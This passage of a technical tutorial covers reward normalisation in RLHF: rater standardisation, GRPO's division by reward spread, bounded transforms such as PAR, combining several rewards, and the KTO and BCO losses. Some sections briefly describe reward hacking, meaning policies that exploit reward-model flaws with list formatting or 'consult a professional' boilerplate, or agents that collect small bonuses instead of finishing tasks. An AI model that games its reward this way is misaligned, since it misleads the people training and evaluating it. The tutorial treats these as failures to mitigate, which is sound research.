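Adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt is harmless, but scaling them differently for each prompt gives each prompt its own effective $\beta$.

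### Standardising each rater's scores

In the rice example, the worse answer got the higher score because a more lenient person rated it. The usual correction subtracts each rater's average score and divides by the rater's spread, meaning the standard deviation of that person's scores. Suppose both raters have a spread of 1:

| Answer | Rater | Score | Rater's average | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
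| A (better) | Strict | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| B (worse) | Lenient | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The answers are now in the right order. Dividing each rater's scores by their spread stops a rater who uses the whole scale from having much more influence on a regression model than one who gives only 3s, 4s and 5s. Developers have to make this correction before they average the scores or train a reward model, because afterwards they can't tell who gave which score.

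The benefit may be modest. In Kreutzer and colleagues' translation study, the same adjustment improved agreement between raters only slightly, so most of their disagreement had causes other than differences in strictness.

Standardising also assumes that every rater saw responses of the same average quality. If one person rated last year's model and another rated this year's better one, standardising gives both sets of scores an average of zero, so they no longer show the improvement. Assigning responses to raters at random prevents this. If that is impossible, the developer can estimate each rater's strictness from responses that several people rated.

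Raters with few scores need more care, because their averages are unreliable. A standard remedy pulls each average towards the overall average:

$$\tilde m_j = \frac{n_j m_j + k\,m}{n_j + k}$$

Here $m_j$ is the average of rater $j$'s $n_j$ scores, $m$ is the overall average, and $k$ is the variance of one rater's scores divided by the variance in strictness between raters. With $k = 2$ and $m = 5$, a rater whose four scores average 3 gets an estimated average of 3.67. A rater whose 400 scores average 3 gets an estimate very close to 3.

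Dividing thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes by the user's standard deviation is a bad idea. A user who has given 99 thumbs-up and one thumbs-down has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the thumbs-down becomes −9.95. The calculation fails for a user who has only given thumbs-up, because the standard deviation is zero. Subtracting the user's approval rate, estimated in this cautious way, is safer.

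### Subtracting the prompt's average

Reinforcement learning estimates how to change the policy from sampled responses. In the simplest method, called REINFORCE, each response contributes $r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$, which is the change in the model's parameters that would make the response more likely, multiplied by its reward. Subtracting the same baseline from every response to a prompt leaves the average of these contributions unchanged, because the probabilities add up to one:

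$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x) = \nabla\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x) = 0.$$

Subtracting a baseline from the rewards reduces noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, each with a probability of 0.5, and their rewards are 11 and 10. If the only parameter is the log-odds of the first response, sampling the first response gives a gradient estimate of +5.5 and sampling the second gives −5. The average, 0.25, is the true gradient, but both estimates are far from it. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from both rewards makes each estimate exactly 0.25.

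PPO trains a second network to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward. It also divides by the group's spread:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$. Another method, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other $G-1$ responses and does not divide by the spread. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that leaving a response's own reward out of the average only multiplies every advantage by $G/(G-1)$. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful response's advantage is 0.75 if we subtract the average of all four rewards and 1 if we subtract the average of the other three.

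These methods need several scored responses to one prompt, but a chatbot user normally votes on only one. A developer who wants to use GRPO with votes therefore has to train a reward model first and use it to score every response in the group.

### Dividing by the spread when rewards are 0 or 1

If a policy succeeds at a prompt with probability $p$, its rewards have an average of $p$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a large group, the advantages are therefore

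$$A_{\text{success}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

| Success rate $p$ | Success, average subtracted | Failure, average subtracted | Success in GRPO | Failure in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +3 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | +0.33 | −3 |

GRPO pushes hard towards a rare success and hard away from a rare failure.

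To see what this does on average, note that the expected value of $r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is $\nabla p$ for 0-or-1 rewards. The baseline adds nothing, so GRPO's expected update is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts, while REINFORCE maximises the average success rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this result and the objectives of related methods. The table shows how much weight each method gives to the same small rise in $p$ at different starting values of $p$.

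| Method | Objective for a prompt | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average only | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Divide by the variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 101 | 11.1 | 4.0 | 11.1 |
| Train only on successes | $\log p$ | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

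The row for groups of eight uses Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups. Very large groups would give a prompt with a 1% success rate five times the weight of one with a 50% rate, but groups of eight give it only 1.4 times the weight. The weight is lower because most groups of eight at $p = 0.01$ contain no successes. When all the rewards in a group are identical, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy.

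Even a prompt with a high weight can produce a small update. If a single log-odds parameter determines the success rate $p$, the gradient of $p$ with respect to that parameter is $p(1-p)$, which is small for very hard and very easy prompts. If the developer only subtracts the mean reward, a prompt with a 10% success rate gets an update 36% as large as a prompt with a 50% success rate. If the developer also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the figure is 60% for a large group.

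Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain success rate. A sufficiently flexible policy would reach a success rate of 1 on every prompt under any of them if fully trained. The choice of objective affects how training proceeds and which prompts improve when the policy can't do well on every prompt.

Their analysis leaves out the KL penalty. When the penalty is included, dividing rewards by their spread multiplies the effective $\beta$ by that spread. The effective $\beta$ is half its nominal value at a success rate of 50% and a tenth at 99%, so the penalty weakens as the policy becomes more reliable on a prompt.

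Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe three popular methods as different treatments of the spread of rewards within a group. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero. Discarding those groups saves computation but leaves an unrepresentative sample. With a success rate of 10% and groups of eight, the remaining groups, which contain both successes and failures, have an average success rate of 17.6%, so a success in them looks less unusual than it was. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the spread rescales this bias without removing it.

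Another idea is to make an all-correct group useful by adding artificial failures to it. According to a formula in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), adding one artificial failure to eight correct responses raises the advantage of each correct response from 0 to 0.33, and adding eight raises it to 0.97. The paper reports that a larger advantage does not lead to better performance. The added failures raise the advantage of all eight correct responses equally, which doesn't show which of them is best.

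### Near ties

With numeric scores, dividing by the spread can turn trivial differences into large advantages:

| Scores in the group | Average | Spread | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.283 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 0.81, 0.80, 0.80, 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.007 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

Both groups produce the same update, although the best response beats the worst by 0.8 in one and by 0.02 in the other. When Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories, its noise had a standard deviation of about 0.045 on this scale. With a judge that noisy, a gap of 0.02 is probably noise, but GRPO would train on it as if it were as informative as the gap of 0.8.

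When a group has only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards keeps the sign of the difference between them but discards its size (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026).

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes the same problem for recommendation systems. If seven of eight responses have equal rewards and the last is one small step higher, the advantages are +2.47 and −0.35, the same as for one complete success and seven failures. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ and makes every advantage in a group of eight about 6% smaller.)

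The paper compares this with dividing by the spread of the whole batch, which contains many prompts. Dividing by the batch's spread keeps the advantages small when a group is nearly tied. The choice matters much less for 0-or-1 rewards, because any mixed group of eight has a spread between 0.354 and 0.535. Dividing by the group's own spread therefore changes the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.51. Numeric scores have no such limit, and in the example above the factor is 40.

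*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's update for a prompt. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so a standard deviation 40 times smaller makes the bound 1,600 times higher if everything else stays the same.

Small extra rewards can cause the same problem on tasks where success is rare. Suppose a developer gives an agent a reward of 1 for finishing a long task and a bonus of up to 0.02 for predicting what will happen next. In a group where every attempt fails, only the bonus varies. Dividing by the group's small spread turns these tiny differences into full-sized advantages, so the agent learns to collect bonuses. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that in experiments of this kind, this division alone made the difference between catastrophic and benign training runs. Skipping groups where every attempt failed only partly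 solved the problem.

A simple protection is to add a constant $\varepsilon$ to the spread before dividing. Most implementations already add a tiny one to avoid dividing by zero. Setting $\varepsilon$ to the judge's noise, 0.045, would reduce the top advantage in the near tie from 1.41 to 0.19, while the top advantage in the other group would fall only to 1.22. Because $\varepsilon$ has to be on the same scale as the reward, it has to change whenever that scale does.

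### Does dividing by the spread help?

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation is practical because it makes the update independent of the reward's scale, so a developer can change reward models without retuning the learning rate. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adds that prompts with widely varying rewards then contribute smaller advantages, which makes training more stable.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, give a more precise argument for right-or-wrong rewards. The success rate $p$ is a curved function of the model's parameters, and a step that is too long for the curvature can overshoot. They prove that the curvature for a prompt is at most proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it is low when the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. Longer steps are safe for these prompts, and dividing by the spread of the rewards, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, provides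 them. Their guarantee for GRPO is better than the one for unnormalised training when the average spread is below 0.4, which is the spread at a success rate of 20% or 80%.

The proof assumes that updates for different prompts don't interfere and that the update for each chosen prompt is exact. The second assumption leaves out the noise that *RAGEN-2* warns about, so the two results don't conflict.

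When Ge and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, dividing rewards by each prompt's spread worked better than dividing by a common spread or not dividing at all. The gain appeared in the middle of training, when reward variance differed most between prompts. At 7 billion parameters, the three versions were statistically indistinguishable.

The best-known objection comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), who introduced Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argue that dividing by each question's own spread biases training towards questions that are too easy or too hard. Dividing by the spread of a whole batch, which is common in reinforcement learning, avoids this because rewards for every question are divided by the same number.

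The Dr. GRPO experiment is often cited against dividing by the standard deviation of rewards, but it does not test that division separately. GRPO also divides each response's loss by its length, and Dr. GRPO removes both divisions. It achieved similar rewards with much shorter incorrect responses. Removing the length division probably explains most of that result, because dividing by length directly reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer.

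Two later experiments varied only whether to divide by the spread, and both got better results without the division. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained small models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and found that the division generally lowered final performance. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), removing the division raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's scores for expressing uncertainty faithfully by 0.06 on average.

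In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped the division for numeric rewards from a reward model because it amplifies noise. Their reward multiplies a response's quality by how different it is from the rest of its group. When rewards depend on the group, the division can change the final policy as well as the speed of training. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* reports a calculation that the division would shift the final mix of two answers by as much as 0.19 in probability, and policies with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the calculated values.

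For right-or-wrong rewards, the evidence does not strongly favour either choice, so a developer can try both. For noisy numeric scores, dividing by the small spread of nearly tied scores amplifies the noise, which is a good reason to use the batch's spread, or a substantial $\varepsilon$, by default.

### Clipping and bounded transforms

Shifting and scaling preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between the rewards for different responses to a prompt. Other transforms change them, usually to make very high rewards count for less. Clipping replaces every reward above a limit with the limit, so the policy gains nothing from exceeding it, while a smooth curve keeps some incentive to improve. Matrenok and colleagues replace each reward with its quantile among the rewards for the reference model's responses.

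Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a curve from a goal. Suppose each response is either good or not, and the aim is to write responses as the reference model would, given that they are good. By Bayes' rule, the policy should be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,P(\text{good}|x,y)$. Comparing this with the formula for the best policy at $\beta = 1$ gives

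$$r(x,y) = \log P(\text{good}|x,y).$$

For a classifier trained on votes, $P(\text{good}|x,y)$ is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, $\sigma(s)$. By the derivation, the reward should therefore be the log of this probability, rather than the log-odds $s$ or the probability itself. The table shows how much each choice of reward favours the better of two responses at $\beta = 1$, beyond the reference model's preference.

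| Chance of a thumbs-up, worse and better response | Log-odds as reward | Log-probability as reward | Probability as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 11 times | 10 times | 1.09 times |
| 50% and 90% | 9 times | 1.8 times | 1.49 times |
| 99% and 99.9% | 10 times | 1.01 times | 1.01 times |

Log-odds strongly reward the policy for improving a response that nearly everyone already likes, even though the reward model probably cannot reliably distinguish a 99% chance of approval from 99.9%. The log-probability barely changes between those values but still separates bad responses from slightly less bad ones. When positive votes are very rare, it is almost the same as the log-odds, so it also magnifies differences that the reward model probably cannot estimate reliably.

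A Bradley-Terry reward has no fixed zero, so Wang and colleagues first subtracted a reference reward and then took the log-sigmoid, giving $\log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$. A response then counts as good if its reward is higher than the reference. For harmlessness, the reference was the reward of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards on each prompt.

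Among small PaLM 2 models trained with many values of $\beta$, those trained on the transformed reward did better than those trained on the raw reward at every KL distance from the starting model, as judged by two other models. The transformed reward also reduced two shortcuts that raise the reward easily, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference reward alone made no difference, as expected, because it shifts every reward for a prompt by the same amount. Applying the curve without the subtraction made results worse, because the curve then flattens at an arbitrary point for each prompt.

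In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ without the logarithm, and call it Preference as Reward (PAR). It lies between 0 and 1 and is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater would prefer the response to the reference. They trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, using PPO with several versions of the reward. A judge model then compared each trained model with the starting model, so a score of 50% would mean no improvement.

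| Reward used in training | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Standardised with a running average and spread | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one spread of the running average | 0% |
| Rescaled to 0–1 by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| $\log\sigma$ of the centred reward | 47.6% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Standardising failed because it only shifts and scales rewards, so a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward model still gets the highest reward. Clipping failed, probably because the limits rose with the policy's average reward.

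The success of the 0–1 rescaling is more surprising, because it also only shifts and scales the rewards. It probably helped by raising the effective $\beta$. The full range of the rewards is several times their standard deviation, so dividing by the range shrinks them much more and makes the KL penalty correspondingly stronger. PAR also shrinks the rewards, because the sigmoid's slope is never more than a quarter. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues raised the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 and the win rate improved. Their table therefore doesn't show how much of PAR's advantage comes from the shape of the curve. Wang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for using a curve, because they varied $\beta$.

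Fu and colleagues say that PAR hardly improves the best checkpoint of a training run. Its main benefit is that performance stays high for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. They also found that PAR has a smaller effect with GRPO. They attribute much of PAR's benefit to steadier training of PPO's baseline network, and GRPO has no such network.

Another reason may be that dividing by the group's spread afterwards undoes much of the effect of a bounded transform. Two responses with centred rewards of 5 and 7 get PAR rewards of 0.993 and 0.999, a negligible difference, but GRPO would turn them into −1 and +1 in a group of two.

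### Several rewards at once

Developers often want a policy to satisfy several requirements, such as correctness and format. They can add the rewards and normalise the sum, or normalise each reward and then add. The results differ when the rewards have different ranges. Suppose correctness is −3 or 3 and format is 0 or 1:

| Response | Correctness | Format | Normalise the sum | Normalise each, then add |
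|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 3 | 1 | +1.15 | +2 |
| Correct, wrong format | 3 | 0 | +0.82 | 0 |
| Wrong, right format | −3 | 1 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Wrong, wrong format | −3 | 0 | −1.15 | −2 |

When the correctness score has a wider range than the formatting score, normalising their sum preserves the greater influence of correctness, whereas normalising each score before adding them gives both the same influence. A well-formatted wrong answer then does as well as a badly formatted correct one. If the developer chose the wider range deliberately, they have to give correctness a larger weight after normalising to restore its greater influence.

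Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* for normalising each reward separately, mainly because normalising the sum erases distinctions. With two responses and two 0-or-1 rewards, the totals (0, 1) and (0, 2) lead to the same advantages, although the better response satisfies one requirement in the first case and two in the second. Normalising each reward separately makes the advantages in the second case twice as large as in the first. GDPO then divides by the spread of the whole batch to stop advantages from growing with the number of rewards.

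They tested this on calls to external tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The model was the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct, and the figures are averages over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO on the sum | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO on the sum, without dividing by the spread | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

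The 0% result shows that magnifying small differences can be useful. When all the responses in a group are equally correct, they differ only in format. Dividing by the spread gives that difference full weight, and without the division it probably remained too small to learn from. Division magnifies near ties in the same way, but here the small difference was real because a format check is exact.

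When models were rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems and for staying within 4,000 tokens, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. GRPO was more accurate in four of the 15 and tied in one, although Liu and colleagues say GDPO consistently outperforms it. *APE* (2026), which trains models to rewrite prompts for image generators, also used GDPO when a judge model scored several aspects of each image. Normalising each aspect separately can magnify the noise in any aspect where the scores are nearly tied, so this use needs some caution.

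Neither way of normalising determines how much a policy should give up on one requirement to satisfy another. Wang and colleagues add the transformed rewards, $\sum_i \log\sigma(r_i - r_{i,\text{ref}})$. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so the total is the log of the chance that a response is good in every respect, provided the separate judgments are independent. For example, one response might have a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities, and another might have chances of 45% and 99%. The sum of the log-odds is the same for both, but the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 at $\beta = 1$, since 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 is about 0.45.

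Weights are a less reliable way to set priorities when one reward is much easier to earn. In the mathematics experiments, the policies learned within about 100 steps to keep their answers short, and correctness fell at first. Liu and colleagues found that cutting the weight on length to 0.75 and then 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model's responses were too long, and that only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

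Giving the length reward only to correct responses worked better. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the model's accuracy was 55.4% before training. GDPO with the ordinary length reward lowered it to 53.1%, while GDPO with the conditional reward raised it to 57.7%. However, 12.3% of responses exceeded the length limit with the conditional reward, compared with 0.2% with the ordinary reward and 85.6% before training.

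## Training directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels

Some methods train the policy directly on votes, without a reward model, as DPO does with comparisons. The $\beta\log Z(x)$ term does not cancel for a single response, so these methods need some other baseline to compare the response against.

Write $\hat r(x,y)$ for the implicit reward, $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$, and $z$ for that level, the reference point. The loss then depends on the difference

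$$u = \hat r(x,y) - z.$$

Training should make $u$ positive for responses with a thumbs-up and negative for responses with a thumbs-down. The methods differ in how they set $z$ and in how large the gradient is at each value of $u$.

### The KTO loss

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) takes its name from two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes: they measure gains and losses from a reference point, respond less and less to each further dollar, and mind a loss more than an equal gain. Ethayarajh and colleagues gave their loss a similar shape:

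$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big) & \text{for a thumbs-up} \\ \lambda_U\,\big(1-\sigma(-u)\big) & \text{for a thumbs-down} \end{cases} \qquad z = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight desirable and undesirable responses. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so $u = 0$ and every response has a loss of 0.5 if the weights are 1. For a response with a thumbs-up, the loss falls to 0.12 at $u = 2$ and 0.02 at $u = 4$. Increasing $u$ further barely reduces the loss, so training soon has little effect on responses that the policy already treats correctly.

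The reference point is meant to discourage the policy from raising the probability of good responses by changing its behaviour everywhere. Such a change also raises the divergence, so $u$ grows less than $\hat r$ does. But the standard implementation treats $z$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the reference point changes how strongly each example affects the update without itself pulling the policy back towards the reference model.

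### Estimating the reference point

The divergence is a sensible choice for $z$ because $\beta$ times the divergence is the average implicit reward of the policy's responses. In the three-response example from the beginning, the best policy's implicit rewards were 0.28, −0.72 and −0.72, and their average under that policy is 0.16. Subtracting it gives 0.12 for the first response and −0.88 for the others, which are the true rewards of 1 and 0 minus the policy's average true reward of 0.88. The average contains the same unknown $\beta\log Z(x)$ as each implicit reward, so an exact reference point would cancel this term for a single vote, as the second response does in a comparison.

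Computing it exactly would require sampling many responses to every prompt, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead reuse the $m$ examples that the computer processes together, called a microbatch. They pair each prompt with the response to the next prompt and the last prompt with the first response:

$$\hat z = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}|x_i)}\right), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1$$

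The method estimates the reference point from mismatched prompts and responses. For example, it might pair the question about freezing rice with a poem that someone else asked for. It avoids the matching responses because people often chose those as clear examples of good or bad writing, which gives them unusually large implicit rewards. If the log-ratios of four mismatched pairs are 0.6, −0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, their average is 0.4, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the reference point is 0.04.

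This estimate takes one extra pass through the network, but $\beta\log Z(x)$ no longer cancels exactly, because it differs between prompts and all the prompts in the microbatch share one estimate. A response to one prompt is also a poor guide to what the policy would write for another. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the bias, but add that people's own reference points are biased too, towards whatever they judged recently. That is a weak defence, since no rater judged the mismatched pairs. If the reference model has already learned from the same good responses through ordinary fine-tuning, the estimate quickly approaches zero, and they suggest setting it to zero to save computation.

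### Weights for unequal numbers of votes

When one kind of vote is much more common, it dominates the average loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2},$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples. With one good example for every ten bad ones, $\lambda_U$ is 1 and $\lambda_D$ is between 10 and 15.

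The weights also set a pass mark. Suppose a share $p$ of the votes on a response, or on very similar ones, are thumbs-up. The average loss falls as $u$ rises if $\lambda_D\,p > \lambda_U(1-p)$, which means

$$p > \frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D+\lambda_U}.$$

If KTO weights thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels equally, it makes a response more likely only when over half of the response's votes are positive. In a dataset with one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, a response with 30% positive votes is far better than average, but equal weights would still make it less likely. Weighting thumbs-up labels 10 times as heavily as thumbs-down labels lowers the threshold to 9.1%, the dataset's average, and weighting them 15 times as heavily lowers it to 6.3%.

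The recommended range comes from experiments in which an effective ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on a mixture of three public datasets and 1 to 1 worked best on UltraFeedback. For a task such as preventing toxic responses, a ratio below 1 may be better. Weighting good examples more heavily is the reverse of loss aversion. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with monetary gambles, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. The form of the loss function was inspired by prospect theory, but the weights are hyperparameters set by ordinary tuning. They balance only the votes that exist, so they don't correct any bias in who votes.

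Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs a learning rate two to ten times as high as DPO's, and they suggest starting at $5\times10^{-6}$ with $\beta = 0.1$. If the implicit rewards of good and bad responses both fall during training, the learning rate is probably too high.

### Binary classifier optimisation

A more direct approach is to use the policy itself as the classifier that predicts votes. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method of this kind, called BCO. It uses the same binary cross-entropy loss that developers use for reward models, but replaces the reward model's output with $u$. The loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$ for a thumbs-up and $-\log\sigma(-u)$ for a thumbs-down.

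Their justification is a link to DPO. Take a preferred response with implicit reward $\hat r_w$, a rejected one with $\hat r_l$, and set $z = 0$ for now. Multiplying out gives

$$\big(1+e^{-\hat r_w}\big)\big(1+e^{\hat r_l}\big) = 1 + e^{-(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)} + e^{-\hat r_w} + e^{\hat r_l}.$$

The logarithm of the left side is the cross-entropy for the two responses. The logarithm of the first two terms on the right is the DPO loss. The remaining two terms are always positive, so

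$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l) \;<\; -\log\sigma(\hat r_w) - \log\sigma(-\hat r_l).$$

If the implicit rewards are 3 for the chosen response and 1 for the rejected one, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the cross-entropy is 1.36. Nearly all of the cross-entropy comes from the rejected response, because its implicit reward is positive. Subtracting 2 from both rewards gives 1 and −1, which lowers the cross-entropy to 0.63. The DPO loss stays at 0.13 because it depends only on the difference between the rewards.

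The gap between the losses is smallest when the shift $z$ is halfway between the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels don't come in pairs, so Jung and colleagues average the implicit rewards of the good responses and the bad responses separately, and set $z$ halfway between the two averages. They use a moving average to keep $z$ stable.

The bound means that reducing the cross-entropy of a set of pairs to 0.2 guarantees a DPO loss below 0.2, but the two losses may still favour different policies. A shared shift also leaves differences between prompts in place. If the preferred and rejected responses have implicit rewards of 3 and 1 for one prompt and −1 and −3 for another, the best shared shift is zero and each pair keeps a cross-entropy of 1.36. A separate shift for each prompt would reduce both to 0.63.

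### When praise and criticism come from different prompts

The bound applies to good and bad responses to the same prompts, but users' votes rarely include both for one prompt. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most of the thumbs-up will be on writing and most of the thumbs-down on code. The policy can then reduce its loss by making all the recorded code less likely, whatever its quality. Since the probabilities of all responses to a prompt must add up to one, the probability taken from the recorded code has to go to code nobody has rated.

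Jung and colleagues correct for this by weighting each bad response by how common its kind of prompt is among the good responses, relative to the bad ones:

| Kind of prompt | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Weight on each thumbs-down | Weighted thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 900 | 200 | 4.5 | 900 |
| Code | 100 | 800 | 0.125 | 100 |

After weighting, good and bad responses have the same mixture of prompts. Real prompts don't fall into clear categories, so Jung and colleagues train small classifiers to predict from the prompt alone whether a vote is positive. The weight is the predicted probability of a thumbs-up divided by the predicted probability of a thumbs-down. This ratio is correct when there are equal numbers of each. If the classifiers can't predict votes from prompts, all the weights are close to 1 and the correction has little effect.

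A test of the correction used good responses mostly from one part of UltraFeedback and bad responses mostly from another, and varied the share of prompts that had both a good and a bad response. When only a quarter of prompts had both, KTO and unweighted BCO made a 1.6-billion-parameter model worse at the kind of task that supplied the bad responses, while weighted BCO still improved it.

In a more realistic test they used GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses in UltraFeedback and counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. The table gives the small model's win rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo after training:

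| Training loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.2% |
| Cross-entropy with the shift | 13.8% |
| Cross-entropy with prompt weights | 14.8% |
| BCO (both) | 16.2% |

A drawback of these weights is that each complaint counts least in the chatbot's weakest subject. In the writing and code example, 800 complaints about code count for only 100. The opposite correction leaves the complaints' weights unchanged and gives each of the 100 good code responses a weight of 8. Jung and colleagues also tried this. It was the best method on responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but it did worse than no weighting on GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses. Large weights on a few examples also make training noisier, whether those examples are good or bad responses.

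### How each loss treats a surprising label

KTO and cross-entropy treat a label that conflicts with the policy's current behaviour very differently. Both change the policy by a multiple of $\beta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$. For a good response with a weight of 1, that multiple is $\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)$ in KTO and $1-\sigma(u)$ in cross-entropy.

| $u$ for a response labelled good | KTO | Cross-entropy |
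|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Cross-entropy and KTO have similar gradients for responses that the policy already scores highly. At $u = -4$, the cross-entropy gradient is near its maximum, while KTO's is almost zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against noise, since a supposedly good response that the policy scores very low may be a misclick. But it may also be a correct answer of a kind the policy has not learned yet, and KTO would barely train the policy on that either. For such cases, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) instead credits BCO with keeping gradients informative across examples.

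This protection is absent at first because every response starts at $u = 0$, where a misclick affects KTO training as much as any other vote. The misclick loses its influence only if votes on similar responses push its implicit reward down. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so long responses can drop out of training after modest changes to the policy. For example, at $\beta = 0.1$ and with $z$ near zero, a 400-token response reaches $u = -4$ if the policy has made each token only about 10% less likely.

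The losses also differ when people disagree. If 60% of the votes on a response are positive, the cross-entropy is lowest at $u = 0.41$, the log-odds of 60%. At 95% it is lowest at $u = 2.94$, so the policy learns how popular each response is. KTO with equal weights has no minimum at a finite $u$. It pushes both responses up, the less popular one more slowly, until the gradient becomes negligible. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that KTO resolves contradictions in favour of the majority, which conflicts with many theories of fairness.

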